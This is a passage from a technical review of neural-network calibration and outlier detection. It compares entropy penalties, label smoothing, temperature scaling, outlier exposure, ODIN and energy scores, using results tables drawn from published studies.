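| Handwritten digits (MNIST), error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% | 0.1 |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 2.0 |
| English to German, BLEU (higher is better) | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 | 2.5 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% | 1.0 |
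| Newspaper speech, word error | 14.2% | 11.3% | 12.7% | not given |

The gains were large for speech, modest for text, and small for images and translation. On CIFAR-10 they appeared only without data augmentation, which creates extra training images by shifting and flipping the originals. For translation, both methods added more than one BLEU point when the network had no dropout, but almost nothing when it did.

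None of these results measures calibration. Perplexity comes closest, since negative log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes, but more accurate predictions also lower perplexity. Plots of the digit classifier's outputs showed that nearly all its probabilities were 0 or 1 with dropout and more spread out with the penalty or label smoothing, but spread-out probabilities aren't necessarily accurate.

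The best values of β suggest that choosing β by accuracy can leave a network badly underconfident on one task and free to be overconfident on another. Digits and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, but the best β was 1 for digits and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The digits value implies a target confidence of 0.48 for a network that was right almost 99% of the time. The CIFAR-10 value implies a target of 0.9996 for a network that was right 93% of the time.

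### The entropy penalty against temperature scaling

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) compared temperature scaling with an entropy penalty. They trained residual networks and DenseNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using either cross-entropy alone or cross-entropy with an added entropy penalty. All the networks kept a form of dropout on at test time, and they averaged 25 noisy predictions for each image. They fitted the temperature on 5,000 validation images. The table gives classwise ECE, which is the calibration error of each class's probability, averaged over the classes.

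| Data and network | Neither | Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 0.205 | 0.146 | 0.108 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 0.324 | 0.156 | 0.129 |
| SVHN, ResNet-34 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-121 | 0.029 | 0.075 | 0.021 |

Temperature scaling beat the penalty in every row. The penalty helped where the original network was badly calibrated and hurt in the three rows where calibration was already fairly good. Laves and colleagues found it could make the networks too uncertain. They do not explain this result, which is surprising at β = 0.1 because the penalised loss with ten classes is lowest at a confidence of 0.9996.

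They also proposed a second measure, which compares the error rate with the entropy as a share of its maximum. The penalty looked far worse on this measure, but the measure has a weak basis, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out. For example, a perfectly calibrated two-class network with a confidence of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time, while its entropy is 47% of the maximum.

The comparison was also uneven because temperature scaling had a parameter fitted for each network, while Laves and colleagues used a single β throughout. A fairer test would choose β on the same validation images, but this would take far more computation than fitting a temperature because each new value of β requires retraining the network.

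### How much the weight matters

In *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences*, Seo, Seo and Han (2018) trained networks with a range of weights β on the penalty KL(u‖p), which is label smoothing in another form. The table gives ECE on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
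|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.241 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.067 | 0.119 | 0.035 | 0.255 |
| VGG-16 | 0.346 | 0.259 | 0.122 | 0.130 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 halved the ECE of the ResNet-34 and nearly doubled that of the ResNet-18, a shallower network of the same design. A weight of 1 made both much worse but helped VGG-16, an older convolutional network that was already extremely overconfident. A weight of 0.0001 should have almost no effect, yet it gave the ResNet-34 an ECE of 0.132, about twice its value without a penalty. Differences of this size between single training runs may therefore be due to chance.

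### Label smoothing as an untuned temperature

If a penalty mainly lowers confidence on all inputs, its advantage should disappear once every network is temperature-scaled. Minderer and colleagues tested this by training EfficientNet-B4 networks on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, a nonzero amount of smoothing always gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how heavily the test images were corrupted.

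They then fitted a temperature to each network on clean held-out images. After this scaling, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. The more smoothing a network had, the lower its fitted temperature. Minderer and colleagues concluded that label smoothing shifts confidence much as a temperature does, but without fitting the shift to data. They recommended training without label smoothing and applying temperature scaling afterwards. ResNets behaved similarly.

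This also explains how papers can reach opposite conclusions. *FedLAS* reports that losses that raise entropy achieve state-of-the-art calibration. When a comparison omits temperature scaling, the baseline is an uncorrected, overconfident network, so even a crude reduction in confidence looks like an improvement.

Horowitz and Gal's results mostly agree. They trained networks with cross-entropy and seven other methods, including label smoothing and focal loss, and chose each method's settings by validation NLL. In the CIFAR tests, the spread in ECE between the methods was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before temperature scaling but only 0.5 to 1.1 points after. The table gives NLL before and then after temperature scaling for some of their tests. 20 Newsgroups is a set of newsgroup messages, and Covertype is tabular data on forests.

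| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.182 → 0.181 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 → 0.849 | 0.897 → 0.895 | 0.846 → 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.768 → 0.768 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 → 1.442 | 1.482 → 1.456 | 1.496 → 1.495 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.641 → 0.636 | 0.785 → 0.707 |
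| Covertype, small network | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.277 → 0.259 | 0.365 → 0.293 |

On the wide ResNet, label smoothing did better than cross-entropy before temperature scaling and worse after it. After scaling, label smoothing did worse in all five image tests but much better with the newsgroup classifier. Focal loss kept an advantage on CIFAR but did badly on Covertype. If the networks had differed only in temperature, scaling would have made them equal. The losses must therefore have changed something besides the overall level of confidence, and the change did not reliably help.

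### A fixed penalty when the data change

A temperature fitted on one kind of data often works poorly on another, so a penalty built into the network might transfer better. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four language models answering multiple-choice questions. The training data came from the same question collection as the test data in the in-domain test, and from general instructions in the out-of-domain test. The table gives ECE.

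| Model | Out-of-domain: original | Out-of-domain: temperature | Out-of-domain: penalty | In-domain: temperature | In-domain: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.143 | 0.022 | 0.213 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.247 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.059 | 0.236 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.273 |

On in-domain questions, temperature scaling calibrated all four models much better than training with the penalty did. Training with the penalty raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points but left the models heavily overconfident. Each training question had one fixed answer, and the pressure to fit those answers evidently outweighed the penalty.

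Out-of-domain, the penalty gave a lower ECE than the temperature on three of the four models, and the temperature left two models worse calibrated than before. For Mistral, however, the penalty cut accuracy from 59.8% to 44.2%. If overconfidence accounts for the whole ECE, average confidence fell from about 93% to 65%. The model became better calibrated because its confidence fell more than its accuracy, and for most users the better calibration does not make up for the lost accuracy.

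Jin and colleagues' own method adjusts a separate temperature and offset for each word in the vocabulary to raise entropy on held-out questions while the model continues to fit its training answers. It had a lower out-of-domain ECE than the fixed penalty on all four models. Jin and colleagues took this as evidence that no single penalty weight is enough, although the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between runs.

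### Changes that no later temperature can make

Unlike a temperature applied after training, a training penalty changes the weights and therefore the features the network extracts from an input. It can change which class the network predicts and raise the network's confidence on one input relative to another. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* suggests that label smoothing leads to more diverse features, and that this partly explains its effect on calibration.

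Changing relative confidence can help or hurt. Networks trained with cross-entropy often give clear examples wider logit gaps than doubtful ones. Neither an entropy penalty nor label smoothing lowers confidence only on the inputs that deserve it. Both pull all examples towards the same gap, which can erase a difference that would have helped to detect errors.

Seo and colleagues ran each training example through the network five times with random parts switched off, and measured how much the predictions varied. The more they varied, the more weight the loss gave to the uniform distribution and the less it gave to the label. At test time the network needs only one run per input.

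On Tiny ImageNet, the variable penalty lowered the ECE of VGG-16 from 0.346 to 0.053, while the best constant weight reached only 0.122. When the researchers held back 10% of the training images to fit a temperature, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than the variable penalty in six of eight comparisons. The variable penalty gave higher accuracy in all eight, but part of that advantage came from also training on the held-back images.

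Partway through training, Horowitz and Gal's method, NeSCal, finds the ten nearest neighbours of each training example in the network's feature space. From then on, it penalises differences between the probabilities that the network gives to an example and to its neighbours. The penalty does not reward high entropy, so neighbours can keep confident predictions if they agree. It targets errors that differ between neighbours. Any overconfidence they share remains, but a softmax temperature can correct it afterwards.

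After temperature scaling, NeSCal had the lowest NLL of the eight training methods in seven of eight tests on images and tabular data. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, its NLL was 0.794, compared with 0.849 for cross-entropy. In all five image tests, its confidence also separated correct predictions from incorrect ones better than that of the network trained with cross-entropy alone.

To check that the neighbours mattered, the researchers linked each example to random ones instead, and the NLL was higher than with true neighbours in all three tests. On the text tasks, NeSCal improved little on cross-entropy, and label smoothing beat it by a wide margin on 20 Newsgroups. Horowitz and Gal suggest that the text networks had less room to change their features because they were built on word or sentence representations that stayed fixed during training.

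## Entropy penalties aimed at outliers and at errors

A developer can penalise confidence only on inputs where the network should be uncertain, rather than on every training example. Some methods penalise it on outliers, which belong to none of the training classes, and others on training examples that the network misclassifies.

### A uniform target for outliers

The basic loss combines labelled examples with outliers:

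L = −log p_y(x) + λ × [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

Here x is an example with label y, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of classes and λ is a weight. The second term is cross-entropy against a uniform target, so it is lowest when every class has probability 1/K. It amounts to label smoothing with α = 1, applied only to the outliers.

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee et al., 2017) calls this loss the confidence loss, and *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija et al., 2018) calls it the entropic open-set loss. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks et al., 2018) uses it as the main version of a more general approach. The three methods differ mainly in where the outliers come from.

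The slope of the outlier term with respect to logit k is pₖ − 1/K, so training lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the others. Rewarding entropy directly would have the same optimum but barely affect very confident outputs. With ten classes and a gap of 14.2 between the top logit and the rest, the slope on the top logit is 0.9 for the uniform target and about 0.00009 for entropy.

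The loss can raise entropy much more on outliers than on familiar inputs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as outliers, and tested it on Devanagari characters. Compared with ordinary training, the loss raised average entropy from 0.32 to 1.98 on the Devanagari characters, out of a maximum of 2.30, but only from 0.015 to 0.050 on digits. With the threshold set to let through 1% of the Devanagari characters, the network accepted and correctly classified 96% of digits, up from 8% with ordinary training.

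Their second loss, Objectosphere, also acts on the features F that feed the last layer. If that layer has no offsets, zero features make every logit zero, so every class is equally probable. The loss adds a multiple of ‖F‖² for outliers and of max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for labelled examples. Outlier features therefore shrink towards zero, while those of labelled examples grow to a length of at least ξ. On the Devanagari test, Objectosphere only slightly raised the share of digits that were both accepted and correctly classified, to 97%.

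### Generated outliers near the boundary

Lee and colleagues argued that the most useful outliers lie close to the training data. They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When they drew 100 outliers from a square 100 units wide, the network remained overconfident in areas around the two classes. When they drew 100 from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only near the classes and unsure everywhere else in the larger square.

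For images, they produced such outliers with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator creates images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes its images for real ones, which keeps them close to the training data. The loss also falls when the classifier has low confidence on these images, which moves them towards the edge of the data. They trained the classifier towards a uniform output on the generated images, updating the networks in turn.

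With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, this method raised the share of scene photographs that the classifier rejected from 14.0% to 39.1%. However, Lee and colleagues chose their settings using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues reran the code with its default settings and measured the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the threshold caught 95% of outliers. For CIFAR-10, this false alarm rate was 32.3% with ordinary training and 37.3% with generated outliers. It fell to 11.8% when they fine-tuned the network trained with generated outliers, using real photographs as outliers instead.

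### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained image classifiers for five or ten epochs with the uniform-target loss and λ = 0.5. For classifiers of very small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. For classifiers trained on Tiny ImageNet or Places365 (scene photographs), the outliers came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. They removed outlier images that overlapped with the CIFAR datasets or the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested each classifier on other kinds of outlier, including noise, textures and photographs from different datasets.

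| Trained on | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers took longer but lowered the error rate to 4.26% and false alarms to about 6%. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers, the method also cut a newsgroup text classifier's false alarms from 42.4% to 4.9% at a threshold that caught 90% of test outliers.

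The higher AUROCs show that confidence fell more on outliers than on familiar images. Outlier exposure also improved calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues fitted a temperature to each classifier on familiar images, then tested it on equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, counting every prediction on an outlier as wrong. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.194 to 0.093 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.223 to 0.048 for SVHN. A real system may meet far fewer outliers, which would make the benefit smaller.

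### Noise and the worst points around it

Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of ReLU networks approaches certainty far from their training data. They used artificial noise as outliers to avoid choosing an outlier dataset. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, then blurred the result and restored its contrast. This noise made up half of every training batch, and the loss penalised the logarithm of the highest class probability on it.

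This lowered the network's confidence on the noise images themselves but not on slightly altered versions of them. In a second method, the researchers therefore changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to search for the version that produced the highest confidence. They then penalised the network's confidence on that version. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

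| Test images | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

The error rate was 8.87% with ordinary training and 8.44% with the worst-case penalty. The penalty sharply reduced confidence on noise and house numbers but hardly changed it on photographs of unfamiliar objects and rooms. It did not remove the problem described by the theorem. The researchers could still reach 99.9% confidence by multiplying random noise by a large enough factor, though the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

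### Transfer to new kinds of outlier

The main objection to these methods is that a network may learn to lower its confidence only on inputs that resemble its training outliers. It can achieve a low uniform-target loss using any feature that separates those outliers from the labelled data, and new outliers may lack that feature. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Learning*, add that the space of possible outliers is too large to sample well, so a hand-picked set may misrepresent the outliers the network encounters in use.

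Lee and colleagues found clear evidence for the objection. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outliers, its rejection rate for house numbers rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but its rate for Tiny ImageNet images, which it had not seen in training, fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of about 80% and, before the penalty, an AUROC below 0.5 on both kinds of outlier. But when they trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, its rejection rates for unseen outliers (Tiny ImageNet images, scenes and random noise) rose from about half to at least 99.9%.

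Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with handwritten digits. Training with letters as outliers protected the network against CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters. A network can separate photographs from digits without learning how digits differ from letters. This suggests that training outliers protect best against inputs that resemble the training data even less than the outliers do.

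This pattern has exceptions. Training with house numbers as outliers barely helped Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier reject random noise. In another test, Dhamija and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with half of the CIFAR-100 categories as outliers. With the threshold set to let through 1% of house numbers, the share of CIFAR-10 images that the classifier accepted and classified correctly fell from 46% to 43%. With the threshold set to let through 1% of images from the other half of the CIFAR-100 categories, that share rose from 23% to 35%.

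The large outlier sets that Hendrycks and colleagues used transferred more widely, but not to every similar kind of image. The table gives false-alarm rates for individual test sets.

| Trained on | Test outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Icons and emojis | 11.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 11.6% |
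| Places365 | ImageNet | 86.3% | 65.3% |
| Places365 | 69 other types of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Training on photographs of natural scenes taught the SVHN classifier to reject emojis, so the outliers used in training need not look like those the classifier meets later. But training on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, taught the Places365 classifier nothing useful about unfamiliar types of scene. The large improvement for Tiny ImageNet is weaker evidence of transfer, because its training and test outliers both came from ImageNet, though from different classes.

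Variety among the training outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most outliers with few false alarms. The area was 0.785 with ten outlier classes, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50, and further classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images made almost no difference.

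The outlier experiments date from 2017 and 2018, and most used networks trained from scratch on small images. A network pretrained on broad web data starts with different features and may already have seen many of the supposed outliers. The false-alarm rates above are therefore a poor guide to how much such a network would gain.

### Penalising confident errors

Other methods lower confidence on selected training examples, so they need no outliers. *Maximum Entropy on Erroneous Predictions* (Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) does this for medical image segmentation, in which a network classifies every pixel of a scan. At each training step, the method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss only for pixels that the network currently misclassifies. One version of the penalty rewards entropy, and the other applies the uniform target.

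With two classes, the penalty does not conflict with cross-entropy. On a misclassified pixel, the labelled class has a probability below 0.5, and both terms push it up. Once the probability passes 0.5, the pixel is classified correctly and the penalty no longer applies. The method therefore strengthens the correction of errors but does not limit confidence in correct predictions. A network that has memorised its training labels makes no errors on them, so it receives no penalty.

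Larrazabal and colleagues marked brain lesions on 60 scans and the left atrium of the heart on 100. They kept 15 of the brain scans and 20 of the heart scans for testing. The table gives average results for networks trained with cross-entropy. Overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted region matches the expert's exactly.

| Loss | Brain overlap | Brain ECE | Heart overlap | Heart ECE |
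|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.755 | 0.00062 | 0.878 | 0.0184 |
| With entropy penalty on all pixels | 0.760 | 0.00410 | 0.881 | 0.0156 |
| With entropy penalty on errors | 0.770 | 0.00044 | 0.883 | 0.0152 |
| With uniform target on errors | 0.777 | 0.00042 | 0.876 | 0.0173 |

On the brain scans, penalising only the errors reduced ECE by about 30%, while penalising every pixel made it more than six times as large. On the heart scans, the two approaches differed little. Most pixels in the brain scans are easy background, which makes the ECEs tiny and a poor measure of calibration on the lesions. On lesion pixels alone, the Brier score fell from 0.280 to 0.213 with the uniform target. After ordinary training, Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on just three scans did about as well, at 0.214 and 0.210.

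### Replacing the labels of the hardest examples

Han and colleagues went further with dynamic regularisation, which makes the network ignore the labels of hard examples. The method ranks the examples in each training batch by cross-entropy loss. It gives the fixed share η with the highest losses a uniform target instead of their labels, and trains the rest with ordinary cross-entropy. An example can move between the two groups during training.

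One test used 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and gave every image from the other 20 a random label from among the 80, in both the training and test sets. The right confidence on a relabelled test image is therefore 1/80. Two other tests used networks pretrained on ImageNet, one evaluated on photographs with altered backgrounds and the other on tissue scans from a hospital that was not in the training data. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

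| Test images | Cross-entropy | Entropy penalty | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, relabelled images | 0.643 | 0.645 | 0.297 | 0.532 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR, all images | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.083 | 0.183 | 0.095 |
| Altered backgrounds | 0.063 | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| New hospital | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.064 |

Dynamic regularisation cut average confidence on the relabelled images from about 66% to 17%, while accuracy on the whole CIFAR test set rose from 60.8% to 62.7%. The ordering of confidence also improved. Dropping the hardest examples from each batch left ECE on the relabelled images at 0.651, so the uniform target was necessary. The relabelled test images came from the same 20 classes as the relabelled training images, so the test does not measure transfer.

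The other two tests do change the data. Dynamic regularisation had the lowest ECE in the table on altered backgrounds, but focal loss did better on data from the new hospital. Han and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to any of the networks, so a fitted temperature might remove part of each difference.

They also proved that, in a simple two-class model with some reversed labels, their method has a lower calibration error than label smoothing. The proof assumes that training starts close to the true weights, so that the reversed labels have the highest losses. Both classifiers in the proof are underconfident. With 20% of labels reversed and α = 0.1, its formulas imply that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 93% of the time with label smoothing and 85% with dynamic regularisation. The theorem therefore does not explain why the method reduced overconfidence on hard images.

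Ranking by loss has the same weakness as Guo's ranking of ImageNet images, because difficult examples with correct labels also rank among the hardest. Dynamic regularisation would tend to give these examples a uniform target, so the network would learn to make low-confidence predictions on unusual class members it could have learned to recognise.

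## Ranking inputs by confidence: when lower confidence hides errors

A user who rejects the least confident predictions relies on how predictions rank by confidence. Temperature scaling and label smoothing both change confidence, and both can move wrong answers up or down the ranking. A developer can undo temperature scaling, but the damage label smoothing does to the ranking is harder to repair.

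### When a temperature reorders inputs

With two classes, the input with the wider logit gap has the higher confidence at every temperature, so the ranking never changes.

With three or more classes it can change. If gⱼ is the amount by which the top logit exceeds the logit of class j, confidence is

p_max(T) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ / T))

where the sum runs over all the other classes. The table gives the confidence for two inputs.

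| Logits | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.44 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, −10 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The first input has one competing class with a logit close to the top class's and another with a logit far below it. The second has two competing classes with logits moderately below the top. At low temperatures, the classifier is less confident on the first input, because the close competing class gets more probability than the second input's two competing classes combined. At high temperatures, it is less confident on the second input, because both competing classes gain probability while the first input's third class still has little. The confidence ranking switches at a temperature of 1.44.

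*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that such switches are rare, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, because a pair changes places whenever its switching point lies between 1 and the fitted temperature, as the two inputs above would at any fitted temperature over 1.44. The paper's experiments on CIFAR-100 are better evidence. Temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks but left their risk-coverage curves almost as far from a perfect ranking as before. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most.

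*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) also found that better calibration did not improve selective classification. Histogram binning made the ranking worse because it gives many different predictions the same confidence, which discards their order.

A fitted temperature can improve the ranking if the logits are right except for their scale. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) used four classes of points, each forming a round cluster in a plane. They multiplied the logits of the best linear classifier by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. Accuracy stayed the same, but the risk-coverage curve changed each time. They warned that researchers could make a confidence score look better or worse by rescaling the logits, and wrote that no scale is the natural one.

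In their own example, however, multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, gives the true class probabilities, because the clusters have a variance of 0.15. No score ranks errors better than the true probability of the predicted class, a 1970 result that Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) cite in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. Fitting a temperature on enough labelled points would recover this scale. A real network's logits are wrong in more than scale, so the best temperature for calibration may not give the best ranking.

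Temperature also affects prediction sets, which include every class whose probability passes a threshold. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two inputs. One has three equally probable classes, and the other has probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Any threshold low enough to include the second input's runner-up, at 0.25, also includes all three classes of the first input, at 0.33 each. At a very high temperature, the second input's probabilities approach 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so a threshold of 0.4 includes its two leading classes and none of the first input's. The second input has the higher top confidence at both temperatures, but its runner-up rises from below the first input's classes to above them. On ImageNet, scaling the probabilities before applying the threshold noticeably reduced the size of the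 largest sets.

### Very high and very low temperatures

At a high temperature every gⱼ / T is small, so exp(−gⱼ / T) is close to 1 − gⱼ / T. Adding up these terms for all K classes, including the top class with its gap of zero, gives K − K(z_max − z̄) / T, where z_max is the top logit and z̄ is the average of all the logits. Confidence is the inverse of this sum, so

p_max ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z̄) / T)

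and inputs rank by the top logit minus the average logit. This difference is 5.33 for the first input in the table and 1.33 for the second.

The second-highest logit then counts no more than the logits below it. In a network with 1,000 classes, raising it by 5 lowers z_max − z̄ by only 0.005, even if that makes it equal to the highest logit.

At a very low temperature, inputs rank by the top logit minus the second, because the smallest gap gives by far the largest term in the sum. Liang, Peng and Sun prove this limit for both softmax confidence and entropy. In the table the gaps are 1 and 2, so the second input ranks first. With two classes, the top logit minus the average is half the gap between the two logits, so the two limits give the same order.

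### ODIN

The high-temperature limit explains much of an early method for detecting outliers called ODIN. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN needs no retraining and has three steps:

1. Divide the logits by a temperature, which can be as high as 1,000, and compute the confidence.
2. Change every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises this confidence. Familiar images usually gain more than outliers.
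3. Run the altered image through the network at the same temperature, and reject it if its confidence is below a threshold.

The table compares ODIN with ordinary softmax confidence. The outliers are Tiny ImageNet photographs, either cropped or shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. The middle columns give the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Network and training data | Outliers | Accepted: softmax | Accepted: ODIN | AUROC: softmax | AUROC: ODIN |
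|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 0.830 | 0.971 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% | 0.704 | 0.907 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 0.929 | 0.942 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Shrunk | 79.2% | 55.9% | 0.722 | 0.840 |

ODIN did better than softmax confidence in every row, though by much less for the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For the CIFAR-100 networks, shrunk photographs were harder to detect than cropped ones, and they were also closer to the CIFAR-100 images by a statistical measure of distance.

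These results combine the temperature with the changes to the pixels. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature usually contributes more, and its exact value hardly matters once it is large. This fits the derivation above, because the next term in the approximation is divided by T² and quickly becomes negligible as T grows.

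ODIN's temperatures are far too high for calibration. With ten classes and a top logit 14 above the average, a temperature of 1,000 gives a confidence of 0.101, barely above the 0.1 of a random guess. Although every prediction's confidence is close to chance, the small differences between them separated outliers from familiar images better than the original confidences did.

The figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Liang, Li and Srikant chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change separately for each kind of outlier, using 1,000 images of that kind. They reported that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) nonetheless revised the procedure to choose the size of the pixel change without outliers, since a developer rarely knows in advance what kinds of outliers will appear.

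### Scores taken straight from the logits

If a very high temperature works by ranking inputs on their logits, the softmax is unnecessary. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), researchers came to this view of ODIN and began using the maximum logit, z_max, as a score. This score ranks inputs in nearly the same order as z_max − z̄ when the average logit, z̄, is about the same for every input. In one ImageNet network that Xia and colleagues trained, the average logit was about 0.003 and varied by about 0.001 between images.

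The energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is usually close to the maximum logit. The energy is minus this number, so familiar inputs have low energy. In the paper's example, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

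Both scores retain the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. They can therefore flag an outlier with only weak features of every class, even if its softmax confidence is high.

But they also lose something. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

energy score = z_max − log p_max

For a given top logit, the energy score rises as confidence falls, because log p_max is negative. Suppose a three-class network gives one input logits of 10, 0 and 0, and another input logits of 10, 10 and 0. Softmax confidence is 0.9999 for the first and 0.50 for the second, which correctly reflects the second input's tie between two classes. The maximum logit is 10 for both, and the energy score is 10.0 for the first and 10.7 for the second. An energy threshold would therefore reject the clear input before the tied one.

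### Scores for outliers miss ordinary errors

Many ordinary mistakes are close calls between two classes that both have high logits, so the height of the logits is a poor guide to whether the classifier is wrong. Xia and colleagues found that the energy score was much worse than softmax confidence at detecting misclassified ImageNet photographs. They cite several earlier studies that found the same weakness in scores designed to detect outliers.

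A deployed classifier usually receives both kinds of input, so Liang, Peng and Sun tested scores on mixtures. They combined the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with 17,256 photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes, and ran them through EVA, a network that is 88.8% accurate on the ImageNet photographs. Every answer on the added photographs is wrong, so the error rate on the mixture is about 34%.

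When inputs were ranked by softmax confidence, entropy, the maximum logit or the energy score, the error rate rose as coverage approached zero, when it should have fallen, and came close to the rate for the whole mixture. Three scores avoided this problem, one based on the distance to the nearest training examples and two based on the margin between the top class and the runner-up.

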